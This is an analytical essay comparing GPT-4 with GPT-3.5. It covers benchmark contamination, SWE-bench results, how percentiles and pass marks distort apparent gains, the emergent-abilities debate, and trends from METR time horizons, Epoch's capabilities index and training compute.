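The results were starker for Project Euler, where Roberts and colleagues had the models answer directly, without running code. Neither model correctly answered any of the more than 70 problems published after the cutoff. On the older problems, GPT-4's odds of a correct answer rose by 48 per cent for each unit of GitHub presence. Since these puzzles normally require a long calculation, it is hard to see how GPT-4 could have produced many of the answers except from memory.

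Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden difference between old and new problems could have influenced the results. One of their checks also did not support the memorisation account, because the models were no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared often on GitHub. But a general rise in difficulty would not explain why GitHub presence stopped mattering at the cutoff.

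These findings do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's search. OpenAI used recent contests for its Codeforces rating, and GPT-4 probably had not seen them. The contamination mainly affects people who tested GPT-4 on older problems and took its success as a sign of how well it could solve new ones.

Memorisation affects the comparison with GPT-3.5 less. On older Codeforces problems, each unit of GitHub presence raised gpt-3.5-turbo's odds of solving a problem by 2.5 per cent and GPT-4's by 4.5 per cent, so GPT-4 seems to have benefited more from problems it had seen. A test made up of old problems would therefore exaggerate the step between the models somewhat. But Roberts and colleagues found GPT-4 ahead at every level of difficulty, before and after the cutoff, and memorisation can't easily explain its lead on the newer problems.

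The choice of GPT-3.5 model matters more. Roberts and colleagues also tried text-davinci-002, the March 2022 version, but left it out of their analysis because it passed less than 1 per cent.

### Repairing real software

Programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, and none of OpenAI's three tests covers this. SWE-bench, introduced in October 2023, was an early attempt to measure it. It consists of 2,294 problems that users or developers reported in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the report and parts of the project's code, and has to write a change that fixes the problem.

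*MAGIS* (2024), a later study that used GPT-4 on the same benchmark, describes the two usual scores. The applied ratio is the share of cases in which the model's change is in a usable form and fits into the existing code. The resolved ratio is the share in which the changed program also passes the project's tests. A model can understand the problem and still fail on the first score, for example by formatting its change incorrectly.

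The original study, *SWE-bench* (2023), tested both models on a sample of 574 problems. ChatGPT resolved one problem (0.17 per cent) when a keyword search selected the files it saw, and four (0.70 per cent) when it was given the files that needed changing. GPT-4, given those same files, resolved about ten (1.7 per cent). That is about two and a half times as many as ChatGPT, but the difference is only about six problems, and GPT-4 failed on more than 98 per cent of the sample even with the right files supplied.

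Most of the failed attempts did not come close to solving the problem. Only about a quarter of ChatGPT's changes could be applied to the code. Across the models in the study, most of the unsuccessful changes fixed none of the tests that were failing because of the reported problem.

GPT-4 could do almost none of this work alone in 2023, but these figures may understate what it could contribute with a person's help. The models had to write the whole change in one attempt, whereas a programmer would run the program, read any error message and try again. A person working with GPT-4 could run the program for it and pass on the errors so that it could try again.

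By 2026 the leading models solved nearly all of HumanEval, so researchers had turned to harder competition problems to tell them apart. HumanEval+ is still used for narrower questions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, for instance, uses it to measure how a request's wording affects the resulting code. On SWE-bench, newer models that could search a project and test their own changes eventually resolved most of the problems in a checked subset. They worked under easier conditions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but that explains far less than the whole difference.

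GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at writing short functions from clear descriptions, especially at getting them right on the first attempt. The improvement was smaller on problems that require an original method, where GPT-4 still failed on about three quarters of the medium LeetCode problems and nearly all of the hard ones. Both models nearly always failed when asked to do a whole repair, so programmers would hardly have noticed a difference there.

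## How pass marks and percentiles change the apparent size of a gain

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. On Codeforces, both models were below the 5th percentile, so the same measure shows no gain. GPT-4 may well have improved more at law than at contest programming, but part of the difference comes from how percentiles work. Percentiles, pass marks and tasks with many steps can all make a gradual improvement look abrupt or hide it.

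### Percentiles

Percentiles distort gains because exam scores tend to cluster near the average. On many exams the scores roughly follow a normal curve, where the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the average and the 90th is 1.28 above it. A model that moves from the 10th percentile to the 90th has therefore improved by 2.56 standard deviations. A model that starts four standard deviations below the average and improves by the same amount reaches only the 7th percentile.

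Bar exam scores, for example, are concentrated in a narrow band. *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, published by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which coordinates the exam, gives candidates' 2023 scores in ten-point bands. In February, 14.7 per cent of candidates scored in the 250s, but only 3.2 per cent in the 210s and 1.5 per cent in the 320s. About 85 per cent scored between 220 and 299, almost exactly the range between GPT-3.5's 213 and GPT-4's 298.

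The table below divides that range into five equal steps. The four models in the middle are invented, and the percentiles are calculated as if scores were evenly spread within each band.

| Score | Percentile, February 2023 | Gain in percentile points | Places where the score passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 (GPT-3.5) | 4th | – | 0 of 41 |
| 230 | 12th | 8 | 0 of 41 |
| 247 | 30th | 18 | 0 of 41 |
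| 264 | 54th | 24 | 8 of 41 |
| 281 | 76th | 22 | 41 of 41 |
| 298 (GPT-4) | 90th | 14 | 41 of 41 |

Each model scores 17 points more than the one before, but the third step adds three times as many percentile points as the first. The effect is stronger outside this range, where a model that rose 85 points from 128 to 213 would gain less than four percentile points, and one that rose from 298 to 383 would gain ten.

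According to Martínez, GPT-4's percentile gain on the bar exam was far larger than on any other exam. But its bar exam score rose by 21 per cent of the scale, less than the 29 per cent on the biology olympiad and the 31 per cent on the hardest sommelier test. On SAT Reading and Writing, GPT-3.5 was already at the 87th percentile, so 40 more points took GPT-4 only to the 93rd.

Coarse grades also distort the apparent size of a gain. On AP Physics 2, GPT-3.5 got a 3, which covers the 30th to the 66th percentile, and GPT-4 got a 4, which covers the 66th to the 84th. The true gain could be anything from almost nothing to 54 percentile points. OpenAI used the bottom of each range in its chart of exam results, so the top grade in AP Biology appears as the 85th percentile.

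### Pass marks

A pass mark reduces every score to a pass or a fail. Each state sets its own, and in July 2023 they ranged from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 272 in Pennsylvania. The model with 264 points in the table would pass in Indiana but fail in New York, which requires 266. With two more points, it would also pass in New York and 11 other places.

A state can also turn a fail into a pass by lowering its pass mark. NCBE lists Iowa's pass mark as 266 for exams before July 2026 and 260 from then on, so a score of 263 went from a fail to a pass.

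The choice of state doesn't change the result for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 scored 47 points below the lowest pass mark and GPT-4 scored at least 25 above the highest. But someone who heard only that GPT-3.5 failed and GPT-4 passed could not tell whether the gain was 85 points or one. If OpenAI had released all six models in the table, the public would have seen three fail, one pass in some states but not others, and two pass, although the score rose by the same amount each time.

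### Tasks that need every step right

Some tasks have a built-in threshold because one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another, then:

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

At 90 per cent reliability per step, a model completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent it completes the task 54 per cent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the question round and asks how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Under the same assumptions, the answer is:

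longest task = ln s ÷ ln p

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 57% | 0.001% | 1 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 97% | 54% | 23 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

A rise in per-step accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent is as large as a rise from 90 to 97, but no ordinary test with 20-step tasks would detect it. A rise from 97 to 99 per cent triples the length of task the model can manage. Task length can keep growing in this way even as the gains per step get smaller, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

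The formula is a simplification. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that the reliability of real models changes over a long task, and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. The success rate can therefore fall faster or slower than the table shows.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about sudden gains before GPT-4's release. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph against training compute, scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing up to some point and then rise well above it. The claimed break is therefore in the trend over compute, not over time.

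"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples of abilities that appeared only in larger models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

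In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the sharp rises came from how researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from the same formula as the 20-step task. If the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly with a model's size, the chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. If researchers instead count the wrong digits, the improvement is gradual.

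Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability to solve problems with longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, the jump disappeared.

Small tests were also part of the problem. A model that solves one sum in 1,000 will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

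"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with 39 preferred metrics. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two of those metrics. One gives a point only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

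Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced abilities that looked sudden. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created every recorded jump. They acknowledged this, writing that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

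Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered that people often want a fully correct result. Anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much better than any other wrong number. He also pointed to tasks where the jump also appears under a smoother metric. When models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, for example, even the loss curve bends sharply. He had seen no good evidence that a smooth metric lets researchers predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise.

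Another criticism concerns one of the methods Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The method divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical step from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The gap is 85 and the typical step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, although the last step looks like a clear jump. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 92 per cent figure, which comes from Wei's own list.

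In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues present stronger evidence against the mirage explanation. They trained more than 30 models for the study, all on the same text, and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM-8K, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. The threshold still appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Once the loss fell below the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

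Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Suppose that share is 30, 50 and 70 per cent at three sizes, and that successful models score 80 and the others score 0. The average scores are then 24, 40 and 56, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size might see 0, 0 and 80.

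Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU after resetting part of a small language model 80 times and retraining it each time. One group of the retrained models could not answer in the multiple-choice format. The split remained when they measured loss instead of correct answers, so the metric alone did not cause it. Repeating whole training runs of large models would have cost them too much. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much a second GPT-4 run would have differed from the first.

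*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It considers it an open question which of the rest reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for claiming such a change, including that the jump should still appear when the metric and the prompt are changed.

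*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the view that progress is smooth. It uses results from about 7,000 model checkpoints to fit S-shaped curves for the best score achievable with a given amount of training compute. Curves fitted to older models also held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the newer models kept exceeding them. These curves describe the best of many models, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls it a challenge to reliably predict a single model's test results.

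### Thresholds that users face

Wei's point about 15 + 23 applies beyond arithmetic, and it is the best reason not to dismiss a jump just because a threshold produced it. A program that is nearly right may not run, and a contract with one wrong clause can be worse than no contract, so people who use a model for such work care about the thresholded score.

Suppose a worker can do a 20-step task by hand in 60 minutes. Checking a model's attempt takes ten minutes, and if the attempt is wrong, the worker still has to do the task by hand. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task 12 per cent of the time, so using it takes an average of 10 + 0.88 × 60, or about 63 minutes, which is longer than working by hand. If reliability per step rises by just seven points, to 97 per cent, the model completes the task 54 per cent of the time. The average then falls to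 about 37 minutes, which saves more than a third of the worker's time.

A jump like this makes a real difference to the worker, even if the model is exactly as good as its training compute predicted. The reliability of the steps is more useful for forecasting the next model, while the number of finished tasks is more useful for predicting how the model will affect jobs.

But the argument holds only for thresholds that exist outside the test. Nobody would start using a model because it scored 266 on the bar exam instead of 265. Users' thresholds also differ. If checking took 30 minutes instead of ten, the model would have to succeed more than half the time to be worth using, instead of one time in six. So even if a model becomes useful suddenly for each user and task, overall use can grow gradually.

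### What these effects explain about GPT-4

Percentiles and pass marks explain much of why the bar exam result looked dramatic, but the gain was very large on any scale. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, a difference of about three standard deviations of the February scores.

The need to get every step right can explain part of the gain on GSM-8K, where GPT-3.5 solved 57.1 per cent of the problems and GPT-4 solved 92.0 per cent. If a typical problem took five steps, these scores would correspond to getting about 89 and 98 per cent of steps right, a gain of nine points instead of 35. The error rate per step would still have fallen from about 11 per cent to under 2 per cent. The two models were also given different prompts on this test.

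Other results depend much less on thresholds. On MMLU, the share of correct answers rose from 70.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, so GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes. Each question is marked right or wrong, but the score is an average over thousands of questions of varying difficulty and has no single pass mark. The same is true of OpenAI's blind comparison of the two models' answers.

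Few of GPT-4's published gains would count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because GPT-3.5 already did far better than guessing on MMLU and solved nearly half of the HumanEval problems. The best candidate is Hindsight Neglect, where larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wei doubts that any change of metric would make that curve smooth.

Thresholds probably also hid some of GPT-4's progress. Both models got a 2 in AP English Language, a grade that runs from the 14th to the 44th percentile, so GPT-4 could have overtaken more than a quarter of the candidates without getting a better grade. Scores for repairing real software may hide more, because a single mistake can make the whole repair fail. If a repair took 20 steps, all of which had to succeed, a model's reliability per step could rise from 50 to 70 per cent and it would still complete fewer than one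 repair in 1,000.

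## GPT-4 against the long-run trends and the forecasts

Few tests can place GPT-4 on a trend that covers several years. Most tests on which GPT-3 could score at all are too easy for models after GPT-4, and GPT-3 would have failed most of the harder ones. Three series span the period: the length of tasks models can complete, an index that combines many benchmarks, and training compute. GPT-4 was between about a year behind the earlier trend and about two years ahead of it, depending on the series and the starting point.

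### The length of tasks

The research institute METR grew out of the team at ARC that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. Its researchers measure a model by how long its tasks would take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a second or so, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password, and the longest take many hours. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted a curve to the results:

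chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50 per cent. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the model's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 3.5 minutes of human work, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. GPT-4 reaches an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about 37 seconds. If success follows a logistic curve in the natural log of task length, these figures imply a slope (β) of about 0.8 and a 9 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

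| Model | Release | Horizon on the 2025 tasks | Horizon on the 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 5–6 minutes |

On the 2025 tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 doubles every 196 days, and growth at that rate over the 1,020 days between the two releases would give a factor of 37. Epoch AI also considers the gain consistent with the longer trend. On the 2026 tasks, the factor is 23, which puts GPT-4 slightly below the trend line drawn from GPT-3.

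The step from GPT-3.5 looks larger. The horizon grew ninefold in a year by the 2025 figures, or sixfold using the 2026 figure for GPT-4. On trend, it would have grown 3.6-fold. Most of the excess is because GPT-3.5 was below the trend line. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days after GPT-3, GPT-3.5's would have been about 90 seconds instead of 36.

GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds is one of the least reliable numbers in the series. The short tasks that Kwa and colleagues wrote for early models mostly take between two and 15 seconds, and the longer tasks mostly take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon falls in the gap between the two sets, and GPT-4's falls near the upper edge of that gap. Success rates also jump at the boundary between the sets, so part of the apparent step may come from how the test was put together.

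The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models were no longer available either, so Kwa and colleagues substituted davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent. They kept the release dates of the originals. If the substitute for GPT-3.5 was better than the March 2022 model, the true step to GPT-4 was larger than the table shows.

The horizon also depends on skills that the exams did not test. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in eight it gave up too early. Only six failed because of faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic. A model could therefore do much better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam and still have a short horizon because it could not recover from its own mistakes.

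### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its index to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model becomes more capable, and that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how steep the curve is. Models tested on several benchmarks link models that have none in common. If model B beats A on an easy benchmark and C beats B on a hard one, the method can place A and C on one scale.

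Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, because in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives these values for some of the models that led at the time:

| Model | Date | Index | Interval |
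|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82–110 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125–134 |

GPT-4 came a year after GPT-3.5 and scored 7.2 points higher. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, until April 2024 the best score rose by about eight points a year, so GPT-4 was almost exactly on trend. GPT-3.5 was more surprising because it scored 8.7 points above the previous leader, released less than two months earlier.

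I would be wary of reading much into that.

Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023, and the intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 121.9, which is lower than the earlier version by more than half the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The index and the time horizon also give different sizes for the step. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, GPT-4's 7.2-point gain equals about 1.4 doublings, but METR's figures show between 2.5 and 3.2. The rule may not hold for models this old, or the gap in METR's tasks may have exaggerated the difference.

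### Training compute

By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 used 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. The two models were released 1,020 days apart, so training compute grew about 4.5 times a year, in line with Epoch's long-run trend of four to five times a year for leading models. Epoch's range for GPT-4's compute implies growth of between 3.2 and 5.9 times a year.

The growth was uneven within those years. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, a growth rate of roughly three times a year. GPT-4 came out only 11 months later and used about eight times as much as PaLM. That was much more than a trend fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM would have predicted, but less than a trend starting with older models would have. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, which found that the compute used in the largest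 training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, GPT-4 would have used more than 900 times as much compute as GPT-3.

After GPT-4, training compute kept growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute after 2.3 years, or growth of about 3.9 times a year, although Epoch AI grades both estimates "Speculative".

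### How many years ahead

The AI Impacts formula converts these comparisons into years. For an exponential trend, it uses doublings instead of units. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, METR's horizon rose from 2 to 36 seconds, which is 4.17 doublings in 3.08 years, or 1.35 a year. At that rate, the 2.54 doublings from 36 seconds to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would have taken 1.88 years. GPT-4 came one year after GPT-3.5, so it was about 0.9 years early.

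With the ends of METR's interval for GPT-4, the answer ranges from zero to 1.6 years. The choice of series and starting point matters even more:

| Series | Last model before GPT-4 | Earlier trend | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | GPT-3 | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | −0.1 |
| Time horizon | GPT-3.5, dated March 2022 | GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 0.9 |
| Time horizon | GPT-3.5, dated to ChatGPT's launch | GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 2.0 |
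| Epoch's index | GPT-3.5, dated March 2022 | 8 points a year | −0.1 |
| Epoch's index | GPT-3.5, dated to ChatGPT's launch | 8 points a year | 0.6 |
| Training compute | GPT-3 | doubling every 3.4 months | −1.1 |
| Training compute | PaLM | GPT-3 to PaLM | 0.9 |

Dating GPT-3.5 to November 2022 instead of March adds more than a year to the time horizon result. The later date shortens the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and makes the earlier trend look slower because GPT-3.5 took longer to arrive. People who first used GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT were in effect measuring from the later date.

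The two rows for Epoch's index don't strictly follow AI Impacts' rules, because the rate of eight points a year comes partly from GPT-4 and later models. The index has too few reliable values from before GPT-4 to calculate a rate from those alone. But no row comes close to the ten-year lead that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, and only rows that begin with GPT-3.5 or PaLM show any lead.

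### GPT-4's year in the lead

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch dates to 29 February 2024, beat it by less than a point. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader after Claude 3 Opus and a median lead of about seven weeks.

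METR's series has the same flat stretch. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did barely better than the original on the 2026 tasks. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, managed tasks of five to six minutes. If task length had doubled every 196 days, it would have managed tasks of about 16 minutes.

If the leading laboratories made steady progress but trained their largest models years apart, we would expect a large step followed by a flat year. Epoch's index fits this account fairly well. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro rises by 6.2 points a year and passes within one point of GPT-4, so GPT-4 arrived about when this trend would predict. The models of the following winter came later than the trend would predict, and Claude 3 Opus is more than four points below the line.

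Another explanation is that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors and they needed a year to catch up. The long lead would then reflect the gap between companies more than the time between training runs. Both explanations can be true, and the index cannot distinguish them because it includes only models with published results. OpenAI's public updates improved little in that time. GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024, scored only 1.5 points more than the original GPT-4.

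Measurement error could also explain part of the flat year. If Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is a few points too high, which is well within its interval, the step was smaller and the following year less flat. The lower score of the June 2023 version is some evidence for this.

Epoch AI finds that growth in the best scores on its index sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, from roughly eight to 15 points a year, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. It links the acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.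 The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

This explanation only partly fits the dates. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch's index, and the jump in May 2024 came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model. The end of the flat year probably accounts for some of the early acceleration. A trend line that starts near GPT-4 and covers a year without progress will be shallow, so almost any return to normal growth will look like a speed-up.

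More frequent releases can have a similar effect. When companies publish a new model every few weeks, the best public score follows their internal progress more closely than when they publish one a year. Epoch checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive leaders, so that the score rises gradually between releases, and still found an acceleration. But its index and METR's horizon both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do well, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between two independent measures would be.

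### Forecasts made before the release

The best-documented forecasts came from a project by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 he commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH. The best models then scored about 7 per cent on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions.

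| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 86.4% |

The forecasters were much too cautious on both, even before GPT-4. Google's Minerva set the record on MATH nine months before GPT-4's release and nearly reached the 52 per cent that the forecasters had expected for 2025. GPT-4's 42.5 per cent, from the early version that Bubeck and colleagues tested at Microsoft, is lower than Minerva's record because Minerva answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. With one answer per problem, Minerva scored 33.6 per cent.

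GPT-4's MMLU score was itself a surprise. It was 19 points above the best score as of June 2022, which had already beaten the forecast by ten points. GPT-4 would have astonished people who had relied on the 2021 forecasts, but those who had revised their expectations in the summer of 2022 had less reason to be surprised.

Public predictions about GPT-4 itself were mostly harder to score. Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* in 2021 that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. The figure spread widely, and Altman dismissed it in January 2023. If the later leak of 1.8 trillion is right, Feldman's figure was more than 50 times too high.

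In December 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up, reason unreliably and fall short of general intelligence. OpenAI's own documents confirmed the first two predictions. Even Bubeck and colleagues, who were far more impressed than Marcus, called GPT-4 an incomplete form of general intelligence. But the same predictions would also have been true of a much weaker model, so they are little help in judging the size of the step.

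In December 2022, Matthew Barnett, who had bet against Caplan on AI exam grades, estimated that the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. METR's later figures suggest his estimate was too low. The time horizon doubled about 2.2 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 4.5 to 5.2 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Other measures could give a different answer, and some people who followed the field closely thought in March 2023 that the second step was the same size as the first or smaller.

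### Had progress slowed?

Those who agreed with Barnett's estimate could argue that GPT-4 was evidence of a slowdown. The time between OpenAI's publications grew from 248 days (GPT to GPT-2) to 469 days (GPT-2 to GPT-3) and then 1,020 days (GPT-3 to GPT-4), roughly doubling each time. If the last two steps were equally large, progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was less than half as fast as from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

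Based on the previous two years, some observers had expected GPT-4 in 2021 and were disappointed when it did not come. When OpenAI released it, one commentator thought it looked like the obvious successor one could have predicted in May 2020, and wondered why it had taken so long. The pandemic may have slowed the work. OpenAI had also spent part of the time turning GPT-3 into a product and building the computer and software for larger training runs.

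The argument depends on the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 being equal in size. By METR's figures, the second step contained 2.1 to 2.4 times as many doublings as the first and took 2.2 times as long, so the pace hardly changed. Training compute supports the argument better, since it grew much more slowly after GPT-3 than Amodei and Hernandez had found for the years up to 2018.

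As with the exam scores, the answer can depend on the choice of scale. Progress appears to speed up in 2023 if measured mainly by the bar exam, but to slow down if measured by the number of days between numbered models.

The lengthening gaps were also a poor guide to the next release. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 in late 2028, but OpenAI released a model under that name on 7 August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4. A company can give a new number to whichever model it likes, so the time between numbers is a weak measure of progress, whether the gaps lengthen or shorten.

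## The models that the public had not seen

METR tests only models that it can run, and Epoch AI's index covers only models with published results. Both trends would therefore miss any model better than GPT-3.5 that a laboratory kept private in 2022, and GPT-4 would look like a larger step than it was. Such models did exist: OpenAI had unpublished versions of its own models, Google and its sister company DeepMind had systems that outsiders could only read about, and Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot. Several of these scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on particular tests, but no published result shows that any of them matched GPT-4 across a wide range of tasks.

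### The GPT-3.5 releases

Most people met GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, but developers had been able to follow it through several versions. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces their descent from a single base model, code-davinci-002, through text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI adapted for chat and sold at a tenth of its predecessor's price.

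Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, collected scores for these models from published papers and their own tests:

| Model | Available from | MMLU | GSM-8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 64.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 60.0% | 55.4% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 64.6% | – | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 67.3% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
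| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 92.0% | 67.0% |

Someone who knew only text-davinci-002 and GPT-4 would have seen a gain of 26 points on MMLU, and the versions in between account for seven of them. But the base model already scored 64.5 per cent in March 2022, and a year of further tuning added less than three points to that and about one point on HumanEval. The releases therefore did not improve steadily towards GPT-4's level.

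The table changes GPT-4's lead more on GSM-8K. OpenAI reported 57.1 per cent for GPT-3.5, but Fu and colleagues got 74.9 from gpt-3.5-turbo with worked solutions in the prompt, which OpenAI had included only for GPT-4. That cuts GPT-4's lead from 34.9 points to 17.1. About half of the published lead came from the prompting, or from OpenAI's use of an older version of GPT-3.5.

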